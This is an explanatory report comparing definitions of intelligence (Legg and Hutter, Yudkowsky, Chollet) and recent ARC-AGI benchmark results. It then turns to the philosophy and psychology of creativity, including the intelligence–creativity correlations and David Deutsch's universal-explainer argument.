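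Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. Any real test has to use a finite sample of environments.

### Yudkowsky's optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a simpler measure in 2008. It ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent would like them, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one it got. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the agent has achieved 10 bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The measure suits arguments about dangerous machines because it is based on how well an agent gets what it wants, without reference to understanding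 or consciousness.

But it doesn't separate skill from resources. If a safe has 1,024 possible combinations, a burglar with no skill can open it by trying them one by one. A skilled locksmith can tell from the feel of the dial which half of the remaining combinations to rule out with each try, so she needs only about ten tries. Both achieve 10 bits because both open the safe, even though only the locksmith used skill.

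Yudkowsky was aware of the problem, and defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. We could therefore divide the bits by the number of tries. The locksmith gets about 1 bit per try, and the patient burglar, who needs about 512 tries on average, gets about 0.02. But suppose a third burglar bribed the owner's secretary for the combination. He opens the safe on the first try and gets 10 bits per try, which makes him the most intelligent of the three by this measure, although all he had was knowledge. A measure of efficiency therefore has to count what someone knew at the start as one of their resources.

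The number of bits also depends on how we count the outcomes. If some marks on the dial make no difference to the lock, counting every position separately may change the number. This is similar to the choice of reference machine, although the choice is easier to see here. There is no obvious list of all the ways the next century could go, as there is for the combinations of a safe.

### Chollet's definition

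In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. A system therefore scores high if it handles very unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge or experience.

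Suppose two chess players have the same rating, but one has played 1,000 games and the other a million. They would score the same on an ordinary chess test. Chollet would say that the first has shown far more intelligence, because she reached the same skill with a thousandth of the experience. This comparison leaves out any difference in prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge can change that figure greatly. Suppose each player started with general knowledge worth another million games, such as a grasp of planning and of how opponents think. The totals are now about 1 million and 2 million, so the first player is only twice as efficient. We need a common unit for knowledge and games to choose between these figures. Chollet measures both in bits, using the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter. For this reason, Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls both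 definitions highly subjective. He argues that a program's success depends on the hardware it runs on and on the people who decide what counts as success, so attributing intelligence to the program alone is pointless. He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation by the whole system, including how fast it adapts and how much energy it needs.

Even so, Chollet's definition comes closest to separating intelligence from what a system knows. It fits the medical student who learns in half the usual time, and it explains why a library would score zero. But the two chess players are equally hard to beat, however efficiently each learned. If an argument about AGI relies on a machine's success at reaching its goals, its skill matters, and needing a million games to acquire that skill makes it no less of a threat. Learning efficiency becomes important when the machine faces something new and doesn't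 have a million games to learn from.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built a set of puzzles around the definition, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs a series of these puzzle sets, called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, so people who know more facts should have no advantage. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence.

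ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and must work out the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than those people took. Some of the games are hidden, so nobody can memorise them in advance.

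On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score by a leading model rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the foundation's latest results, published on 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On ARC-AGI-2, whose competition entries must run offline, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%.

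With a different harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini scored 97.5%. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July example in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could keep its earlier reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

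After the September results, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credited the harness with the higher score. That seems too strong, because the harness doesn't contain solutions to the games. It lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. Still, using the same harness for every model makes it easier to compare models from different companies. Bennett's point about programs and hardware applies here, because the model with its memory and the model without it are different systems, and each score is correct for the system that was tested.

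These results show that AI systems can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by exploring it for a few moves. They do far better than they did in the spring, with or without the provider adapter. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels by writing itself compact rules for how each game worked. People who thought language models could only repeat what they had read now have to explain how the models solve unpublished games.

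The scores don't show that the models are efficient learners in Chollet's full sense, because the test counts the actions a system takes in a game but not the practice it had before. Someone who had played ten thousand similar games would need fewer moves in the next one, and language models learn from far more text and exercises than any person could get through. Hiding the games keeps systems from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. The winners of the 2025 competition, for instance, trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

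Small models trained from scratch are a better test of Chollet's idea. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training one in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by the end of 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Large models score much higher, but the small models learned from so much less experience that they might well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Nobody can say for certain without measuring everything the large models learned beforehand.

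High scores also don't mean that a system can do any job a person can. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). ARC games are unfamiliar, but they are also small and self-contained, and a player can soon tell whether a move has worked. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

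### Can anything learn without prior knowledge?

Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, but even an ideal learner needs some prior knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show why a learner can't work without any.

Suppose a learner sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits. Whatever the first two digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so any fixed rule for guessing, such as "repeat the last digit" or "do the opposite", is right for exactly four of the eight. Seeing more digits first doesn't help. Even after a million zeros in a row, one possible sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. If all the sequences are equally likely, the earlier digits give no information about the next one, and no learner can be expected to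 guess better than any other.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this to many kinds of learning and search. A learner can beat guesswork only if some possibilities are more likely than others and it is built to favour the more likely ones. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a particular range of tasks and the odds of meeting each one. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the no-free-lunch result because it treats simple environments as more likely, which is already an assumption about the world.

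The theorems mean that some assumption has to come before any learning from experience, since a learner without one couldn't use its experience to choose between 0 and 1. They don't limit how good a learner can be in our world, where some sequences are more likely than others and a learner that expects the sun to keep rising will do much better than one that expects the opposite.

Whether this starting assumption counts as knowledge depends on the definition. A baby may expect objects to keep existing when they are out of sight, but have no justification for this and perhaps not believe it in the ordinary sense, so it may not have propositional knowledge. On Deutsch's account the expectation is knowledge, because it is useful information about the world that lasts in the baby's genes or brain. Popper also thought that people and animals are born with expectations, which experience corrects.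 In Deutsch's sense of the word, there is no intelligence without knowledge, even if that knowledge includes no facts about chess or medicine.

A system may need little knowledge to get started. CompressARC, which won third place in the 2025 competition's paper awards, had no earlier training and no outside data. It learned from one puzzle at a time, and its main built-in assumption was that the right answer is the one that allows the shortest description of the puzzle. ARC Prize puts its score at 20–34% on the first version of the test and 4% on the second. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that also relies centrally on a preference for short descriptions, but adds hand-built detectors for the kinds of pattern that core knowledge covers. Without a neural network, it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles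 of the second version, at a cost of a small fraction of a cent each. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the extra knowledge may not explain all of the difference in scores.

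## Is creativity a kind of knowledge or something added to it?

Learners need some prior knowledge, but it doesn't include what they will discover. The gap is largest in creative work, where nobody knows the result beforehand. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about whether a maker's knowledge can explain how they produce something new. More recently, psychologists have tested whether people who know more or reason better also have more original ideas.

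### Inspiration and genius

In Plato's dialogue *Ion*, Socrates argues that good poets do not compose by knowledge or skill. A charioteer, a fisherman or a general applies methods and could teach them to an apprentice. He says a poet has no such method and can compose only when a god has driven out his reason. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the poet isn't really the poem's creator. Plato didn't think this about all the arts. Even in the *Ion*, he credits painters and sculptors with skill, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Plato's Aesthetics*. Aristotle thought that poets also reason about their work, since they choose means, such as a plot with a twist of fate, to produce particular emotions in an audience.

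Immanuel Kant attributed genius to natural talent instead of a god. In 1790 he defined it as the ability to produce exemplary works that can't be made by following a definite rule. Other artists can study such a work and extract rules from it, but the genius didn't follow those rules and can't explain where the ideas came from. Kant denied that Isaac Newton was a genius, because Newton could set out his steps and other people could learn them. Paul, in *Historical Treatments of Creativity in the Western Tradition*, thinks Kant was trying to solve a "Paradox of Creative Agency": original ideas have to come to the genius unbidden, yet we give the genius credit for them.

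Kant's contrast between artists and scientists is hard to accept. Newton could show why his theory followed from the evidence, but that doesn't explain how he came to think of it. Similarly, a student can follow every step of a proof without knowing how to find another proof.

The philosopher Berys Gaut reconstructs a Kantian argument that nobody can learn to be creative, because all learning consists in following rules and following rules is incompatible with being creative. Gaut replies that these premises imply only that learning isn't itself a creative activity. Someone could still learn from a dull manual how to write inventive stories. He also rejects both premises. An algorithm fixes every step and the outcome, but a heuristic is only a rule of thumb, such as the advice to mathematicians to try special cases or look for a related problem. A student who follows that advice still has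 to decide which special case to try and work out what it suggests.

### The puzzle of knowing in advance

A general puzzle underlies these arguments. If a maker already knew how to reach a result, producing it was routine, so it wasn't creative. If she didn't know, she reached it by luck and deserves no more credit than a lottery winner. Either way, her own ability doesn't explain a creative result.

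*Explaining creativity* (Kronfeldner, 2017) connects this to a paradox in another of Plato's dialogues, the *Meno*. The paradox is that we can't search for something we know, because we already have it, or for something we don't know, because we wouldn't know what to look for.

The usual answer to the puzzle in the *Meno* is that a person can know what a solution has to do without knowing what it is. A medical researcher knows that a cure must kill the bacteria and spare the patient. She doesn't know which compound will do this, but she can recognise it by testing it. Her success isn't just luck, because she set the test and knew which compounds were worth trying. This answer works less well for art, where the maker may have no test in advance. Picasso made 61 sketches for *Guernica*, and he may have found out what he wanted partly by drawing them. In *Creative Ignorance*, Ross similarly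 criticises the idea that a maker starts with a complete plan and then imposes it on the material.

The other half of the puzzle arises because "knowing how to reach the result" can mean two things. A potter who has made a thousand identical pots knows a procedure that will produce another. The medical researcher has spent years learning how to look for a cure, but this know-how doesn't guarantee that she will find one. Only the potter's kind of knowledge makes the work routine, so creative ability could consist largely of know-how about searching.

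Maria Kronfeldner's own view is that creativity requires originality and spontaneity, both of which come in degrees. Originality is partial independence from any existing model the maker might have copied, and spontaneity is partial independence from what the maker already knows. A potter who reuses a technique she invented is being original, but she isn't being creative at that moment, because she is following her own routine.

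Kronfeldner illustrates this with the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Historians doubt the story, and she uses it only as an illustration. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry made the discovery likely but wasn't enough, and he also needed a coincidental influence from outside the problem. But Kekulé already knew about snakes, so in this example independence from prior knowledge means independence from the knowledge that seemed relevant. By Kronfeldner's definition, creativity always involves more than applying what one already knows about a problem, but the definition doesn't specify what else is involved, which in Kekulé's case may have been more knowledge.

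Some philosophers think creativity requires a much stronger kind of independence. Carl Hausman argued that nothing is genuinely new if earlier causes explain it, which would rule out creativity in any deterministic system. Kronfeldner objects that this confuses creativity with free will. If people have that freedom, they presumably all have it equally, so everyone would be equally creative, and even voting would be a creative act.

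Gaut defines creativity as a disposition to produce new and valuable things through one's own choice, understanding and judgement, and a disposition includes the motivation to use the ability. We wouldn't call someone creative who could write good stories but never did, despite having plenty of chances. The engineer Paul MacCready said that he took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. Without the debts, he might have had the same knowledge and skill but never built the aircraft. On Gaut's definition, then, two people with the same knowledge could differ in creativity. This report uses "creativity" to mean only the ability, so motivation affects whether people use their creativity but isn't part of it.

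### Ordinary thinking and blind variation

The psychologist Robert Weisberg thinks creative people apply ordinary thinking to a deep knowledge of their field. They remember things, draw analogies, notice what went wrong and try again. Kronfeldner also prefers this kind of explanation. Psychologists already have evidence that these processes exist, and she sees no reason for a special creative process to have evolved if faster and more complex combinations of ordinary ones would be enough. She compares creativity to the weather, in which the same physical principles explain a storm and a mild breeze. But she accepts that it is still hard to explain how these processes combine to produce a particular idea.

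Weisberg's view makes knowledge very important, but it doesn't imply that creativity is knowledge, since a library has the knowledge without the thinking.

Donald Campbell, another psychologist, put more weight on trial and error. In 1960 he described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". People produce ideas without knowing which will work, then judge them and keep the good ones. Campbell argued that the first stage has to be blind, since anyone who could foresee the answer would already have it. He regarded creative thought as one of several processes that produce knowledge. Popper's account of guessing and criticism is similar. Deutsch, who restricts creativity to creating explanatory knowledge, follows Popper.

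Whether Campbell was right depends on what "blind" means. If it means that all possibilities are equally likely, neither ideas nor genetic mutations are blind. It could instead mean undirected, as mutations are. Tall trees, for example, don't make a mutation for a longer neck more likely to occur in a giraffe. Kronfeldner argues that ideas are directed, because what people know about a problem affects which ideas they have as well as which ones they keep. "Blind" could also mean only that success isn't guaranteed. Campbell was clearly right in that sense, but Kronfeldner thinks this redescribes creativity without explaining it, much as saying that opium has a sleep-inducing power doesn't explain why it makes people sleepy.

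The psychologist Dean Simonton, who developed Campbell's theory, now treats blindness as a matter of degree. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula is hardly blind, while letting one's mind wander is fairly blind. He had earlier suggested that ideas come from an unconscious process of chance combination, which Kronfeldner considers too hidden to test.

Her criticism is convincing about the source of ideas, but she underrates selection, the other half of Campbell's theory. Selection helps explain how people can reliably get good results from unreliable guesses. It also fits some of Simonton's historical findings. The creators who produced the most works were the most likely to produce important ones, and they tended to do their best work in their most productive years. We would expect this if even great creators can't predict very well which of their projects will succeed,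 although energy or good health could also raise both the quantity and the quality of someone's work.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three ways of producing something new. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.

Her other two kinds involve what she calls a conceptual space, a set of basic elements and rules for combining them, such as the rules of chess or of English grammar. Exploratory creativity finds something the existing rules allow. Charles Dickens described Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Nobody had written that phrase before, but English grammar already permitted a long string of adjectives. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Arnold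 Schoenberg produced atonal music by dropping the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, so his music was impossible under the old rules.

Transforming a space uses existing knowledge, as combining and exploring do. Schoenberg had to know the rule about keys in order to drop it, and he needed a trained ear to tell whether the result was worth hearing. The boundary between exploring and transforming depends on how we describe the space. If we define it as every way of arranging the twelve notes of the scale, Schoenberg was exploring it. Someone who claims that a person or a machine can explore but never transform therefore needs to specify which rules that person or machine can't change.

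### Do intelligent people score higher on creativity tests?

Psychologists have mostly studied creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Task, for example, people list uses for a common object such as a newspaper. Researchers count the answers to score fluency, or judge how original they are.

A 2005 meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It covered 21 studies and 45,880 participants, according to RIOT IQ (2026). *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig et al., 2021) analysed 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found an average of 0.25. Gerwig and colleagues attribute the higher average to their correction for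 measurement error.

A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in intelligence account for about 6% of the variation in divergent thinking. If the scores follow bell curves, someone with above-average intelligence has about a 58% chance of being above average in divergent thinking, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The correlation between intelligence and creativity scores depends on how researchers run the creativity test. It almost disappeared when they presented the task as a game, and rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when they used test-like conditions, told people to be creative and scored the originality of the answers. The correlation didn't clearly depend on whether the intelligence test measured reasoning or knowledge, with averages between 0.23 and 0.28 for all types. General knowledge therefore seems to help about as much as fluid intelligence. These results don't test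 Weisberg's theory, though, because thinking of uses for a newspaper doesn't require deep knowledge.

Across 47 studies with 10,391 participants, Miroshnik, Forthmann and colleagues (2023) found a stronger correlation, 0.47, between divergent thinking and the ability to retrieve things from memory. This suggests that it matters how easily people can get at what they know. But psychologists often measure retrieval by asking people to name as many things in a category as they can, which is a lot like listing uses for a newspaper, so the similarity of the tasks may explain some of the correlation.

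Measurement error can't fully explain why scores on intelligence and creativity tests correlate so weakly. Typical reliabilities for the two kinds of test are 0.79 and 0.78, so if both measured the same ability, we would expect an uncorrected correlation of about √(0.79 × 0.78), or 0.78. The actual correlations are far lower, so the tests measure largely different things. Some of those things, such as typing speed, have little to do with creativity, so the low correlations may exaggerate how distinct the two abilities are. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) cites research that used broader sets of tests and statistical models to filter out the peculiarities of each test. That research found correlations between 0.40 and 0.51.

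Even a correlation of zero between intelligence and creativity scores wouldn't show that someone could be creative without being intelligent. Everyone who takes the Alternate Uses Task in English needs a basic grasp of the language, but that grasp won't predict their scores, because they all have it. In the same way, creativity might require a level of intelligence that nearly all the participants have. A high correlation wouldn't prove that the two abilities were identical either, just as arms and legs are different limbs even though people with long arms tend to have long legs. The correlations also describe differences among humans, whose abilities may go together because of health or schooling, so they don't show whether a machine with one ability would have the other.

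Performance on a ten-minute test may also have little to do with real creative work. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement*, analyzed 117 correlations from 30 studies between intelligence and creative achievements such as publications, inventions and awards. The average correlation was 0.16, and it was higher in science than in the arts. They also describe a long-term study of 1,594 people in which childhood reasoning scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with creative achievement at age 52. Achievements depend on opportunity, persistence and choice of career as well as ability, so we should expect a weak relationship even if intelligence contributes a lot to having good ideas.

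### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain level, usually an IQ of 120. Researchers often attribute this hypothesis to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, but Weiss and colleagues explain that he said a high IQ was almost necessary, though not sufficient, for high divergent thinking. If he was right, nearly all people with low IQs will have low creativity scores, while people with high IQs will have scores ranging from low to high. Average creativity could then keep rising with IQ at every level, whereas the threshold hypothesis predicts that it levels off. Guilford looked for a point where it levels off and didn't find one.

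Kim found correlations of 0.24 below an IQ of 120 and 0.20 above it, which is not a significant difference. Weiss and colleagues tested two further samples, of 456 and 438 people, using three methods that don't split people at an arbitrary score. They found no threshold and recommended abandoning the idea.

Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, studied 9,358 students in an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. They found no break at 120 either, but their best model had one at about 102. Ten extra IQ points went with about one more idea on the Alternate Uses Task below that point and about 0.3 more above it. The model fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the researchers counted ideas without judging their originality. The students' average IQ was about 120, so relatively few scored below 102. *A conditional threshold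 hypothesis for creative achievement*, a study of 1,276 people in the United States, found some evidence that the threshold depends on openness, a personality trait that includes intellectual and artistic curiosity. But there is little support for a general rule that extra intelligence stops helping at 120.

### Does expertise help or hinder?

Weisberg's theory predicts that people need to know a field well before they do original work in it. Howard Gardner found that creators typically spent about ten years learning their field before making a significant contribution. Anders Ericsson found that people needed about 10,000 hours of deliberate practice to reach a world-class level in areas such as music and medicine. That is roughly four hours a day, five days a week, for ten years.

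These findings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because studies of successful creators leave out people who spent ten years learning a field and then contributed nothing new. Ericsson also measured how well people performed, and a violinist can play superbly without composing anything. Still, if untrained outsiders often made major contributions, Gardner's average would be much lower. Accordingly, in the minimal theory of creative ability, which Encyclopedia.pub summarises, expertise and intelligence are the two things essential to explaining why some people are more creative than others.

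Knowledge can also hinder creativity. Simonton found that creativity rose with formal education up to a point and then fell. The fall may be because long schooling reinforces established ways of thinking, or because some highly creative people leave education early to get on with their work.

Experiments give more direct evidence. When psychologists asked children and adults to draw people who couldn't exist, most of the drawings still had heads, limbs and eyes. In another experiment, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave two groups misleading hints about some problems. One group kept working, while the other did an unrelated but demanding task before returning to the problems. The second group solved more of them, presumably because the misleading ideas had faded. But participants had been given those ideas only minutes earlier, so the result doesn't show that years of expertise can mislead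 people in the same way.

Experts' knowledge may make them think of familiar ideas first, but it may also help them recognise a good unfamiliar one. For example, someone who knew no chemistry could have dreamed of a snake biting its tail without learning anything about benzene.

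## What does David Deutsch mean by creativity, and does his argument work?

David Deutsch uses "creativity" to mean the ability to create new explanatory knowledge, which a being either has or lacks. Psychologists' tests, by contrast, place people on a scale from less to more creative. Deutsch thinks that people in general have this ability, including small children and adults who never invent anything, and that no other animal does. He concludes that people could come to understand anything a machine could understand.

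His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) sets out the argument at length, and Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, gives a shorter version. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody derives theories from data. People guess them and then look for errors in their guesses.
2. The ability to create new explanations in this way sets people apart from other animals and from ordinary computer programs.
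3. This ability is all or nothing. A being that can create some explanations could create any possible explanation, given enough time and memory.
4. No mind can therefore be of a higher kind than ours. It could only be faster or have more memory.
5. An AGI would be a program with this ability, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

### Guesses and explanations

Deutsch gives the example of someone learning to make fire by watching an elder, who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and puts dry kindling in it. The learner sees only the movements and has to guess what each one is for. Otherwise she might copy the way the elder sits and leave out the kindling. Most of her guesses will be wrong at first, so she also needs a way to find her mistakes. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating isn't enough, because it uses evidence only to adjust the probabilities of hypotheses the learner already has.

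This is right about any real learner. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI avoids the problem by starting with every hypothesis a computer could express, which is one reason no computer can run it. But a program can also make guesses and test them, so Deutsch's argument also needs the claim that people's guesses are special because they are explanations.

He defended that claim in Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files III* (2024). Biological evolution also works by variation and selection, but every small change has to leave an organism that can survive. Wings could evolve only from something that could gradually become wings. Evolution couldn't produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because a large one hits only once every few million years and half a system would be useless until then. People can work out why an asteroid is going to hit, so they can design the whole system in advance. Similarly,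 an aeronautical engineer can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without testing it on a plane.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, made a similar point about software in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidates through random changes and selection. The commenter thought such an algorithm was unlikely to find an explanation of dark matter, because at each step it would need some way to identify the more promising explanations. This is a good reason to think explaining something is different from adapting to it step by step, but it doesn't show that the ability to explain is all or nothing.

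### From universal computers to universal explainers

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch gives the chip in his washing machine as an example, and he argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that the brain is another. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that extraterrestrials might understand things we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch replied that any special hardware they had would only be another computer, and that an artificial add-on could do the same job for us. On this argument, they could differ from us only in speed and memory, and technology could make up for both differences.

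But if this is true of our brains, it is also true of a chimpanzee's. Deutsch told Patel that someone who knew enough could probably rewrite an ape's brain to run a fully human mind. We wouldn't infer from this that apes can understand quantum mechanics, because they have the hardware but not the program. Our brains might be able to run an extraterrestrial's program, but that doesn't show that we could understand the same things with our own. Universal computation therefore doesn't imply universal explanation. Deutsch doesn't claim that it does. He thinks people also need the right software, so he needs a separate argument about the software.

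Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, also distinguished computing from understanding. One said that with an endless notebook and endless time they could probably compute A(5,5), an enormous value of the Ackermann function, by following the rules, and still not understand the result. Another imagined teaching their kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic without the child knowing why anyone would want to. Deutsch could answer that the child will grow up and learn why. That is true of logic, but the dispute is about whether people can learn to understand every possible explanation.

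One of Deutsch's arguments about software is that anyone who thinks something is beyond human understanding has to explain why. Otherwise, he told Patel, the claim is no better than suggesting that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians gave an argument when they showed that some propositions are undecidable, and people can still understand a lot about a function whose values they can't compute. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his own view, which he regards as philosophical.

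This is a good reason to doubt any particular limit that someone proposes, but a much weaker reason to think that there are no limits, which is a claim about every possible explanation. The fact that nobody can give an example of an idea that humans can't have doesn't support that claim either. As a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observed, we couldn't think of such an idea if there were one.

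Deutsch also relies on an analogy with what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small change makes a limited system unlimited. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits can represent any whole number if their value depends on their position. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a LessWrong post from 2017, applies this idea to minds. It argues that because guessing and criticising work on any subject, a mind that could do this for only some subjects would be harder to build than one that could do it for all of them. It concludes that a being either is a "universal knowledge creator" or cannot create knowledge at all.

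The history of computing supports only part of this. There is a sharp boundary between universal computers and other machines. Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine would have been universal, while his Difference Engine was not, but it could still calculate tables of polynomials. Similarly, there might be a sharp boundary between universal explainers and other beings, some of which can still explain a little. Computer scientists also have an exact definition of universal computation and can prove that a design meets it, but nobody has a comparable definition of universal explanation.

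One critic of the post objected that people can't yet build many things, so calling people universal expresses only a hope. A defender replied that our ancestors on the savannah couldn't build a nuclear reactor, but had the potential to. The critic answered that this was like claiming to have been on the moon because one hopes to become an astronaut. The defender's example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we have reached our limits, but past progress can't show that we have no limits. Deutsch may be right that no higher kind of mind is possible, but the analogy with computers doesn't establish it.

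### Differences between people

Patel thought differences in human ability were a problem for Deutsch's theory. He said 21–24% of Americans in a national literacy survey were at the lowest level and couldn't do things like total a bank deposit slip. If these people could never have come up with the theory of quantum computing, not everyone is a universal explainer.

Deutsch answered that brain damage does limit some people, but it can't account for almost a quarter of the population. For the rest, he thinks the difference is in their software, which includes their interests and their culture. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn a foreign language, but they learned one quickly when they had to emigrate. He thinks someone who can't read a driving licence is in a similar position, except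 that they may have to learn much of a culture as well as a language.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is what we would expect if one person took the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that the twins share. Genes would then affect how people treat a child rather than how well the child's brain works. Patel objected that researchers would have to have missed this trait even though different families reliably reacted to it.

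Another of Deutsch's examples strengthens Patel's objection. Deutsch told Naval about an imaginary baby with an inborn talent for matching patterns. The talent might lead the baby to become a mathematician, or his parents might worry that he was too attached to his blocks and make him play outside. But if parents react in such different ways, twins who grow up apart should end up less alike. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, a public dialogue, the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Deutsch that twin studies don't show how genes have their effect. Genes might work through a person's appearance, or lead clever children to spend more time in libraries. But Pinker didn't think anyone could dismiss the findings.

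Deutsch could accept that genes explain much of the variation in IQ and still say that nearly everyone could eventually understand quantum computing. Two universal computers can differ enormously in speed and memory, and he told Patel that software can be genetic too, although this doesn't make it unchangeable. But "eventually" might mean after 200 years of study. Someone who would die before finishing is a universal explainer only in the sense that technology might one day give them more time or a better memory. An AGI could also far outperform all of us without being a higher kind of mind, though Deutsch expects us to catch up by using the same technology.

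### Cats, orcas and robot scientists

Patel also asked about a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to be making a guess and testing it. Deutsch replied that instinct deals with new situations all the time. A wolf chasing a rabbit runs through a pattern of trees it has never seen before, and its genes contain a program that turns what it sees into suitable movements. In his view, the chase takes much more sophisticated programming than telling a scary story about a wolf, even though only the story takes creativity.

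Deutsch's reason was that the same program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. That can't be the difference, because he allows in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and an exact copy of that program would also do the same. His example of a dog stuck in a bush is more convincing. The dog shakes itself until it comes free, but has no concept of making things worse for a moment to get out. An animal that understood why it was stuck could work out that this would help.

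The 2017 post claims that dogs can't create any knowledge. When a commenter asked about a dog that learns to open a box, the author answered that the dog's genes contain flexible algorithms and the dog only tunes their parameters. Another commenter pointed to orcas that deliberately strand themselves on beaches to catch seal pups. Only two groups of orcas were known to do this, and there was evidence that the adults taught the young. A defender of the post suggested that the cause was still in the orcas' genes, and that even enemies in video games can store data and use it later. A critic objected that this made the theory unfalsifiable, since anyone could describe any new behaviour as tuning.

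Genes may well explain why orcas can learn this technique, but they probably don't explain where it came from, because nearly all orcas don't use it. The technique is useful information that has passed from one generation to the next, so by Deutsch's definition it is knowledge. The post therefore seems wrong about animals in general. Deutsch can still say that animals don't create *explanatory* knowledge, which is all his definition of creativity requires. He cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. In Deutsch's account of that research, apes learn useful behaviour from each other without ever understanding what it is for.

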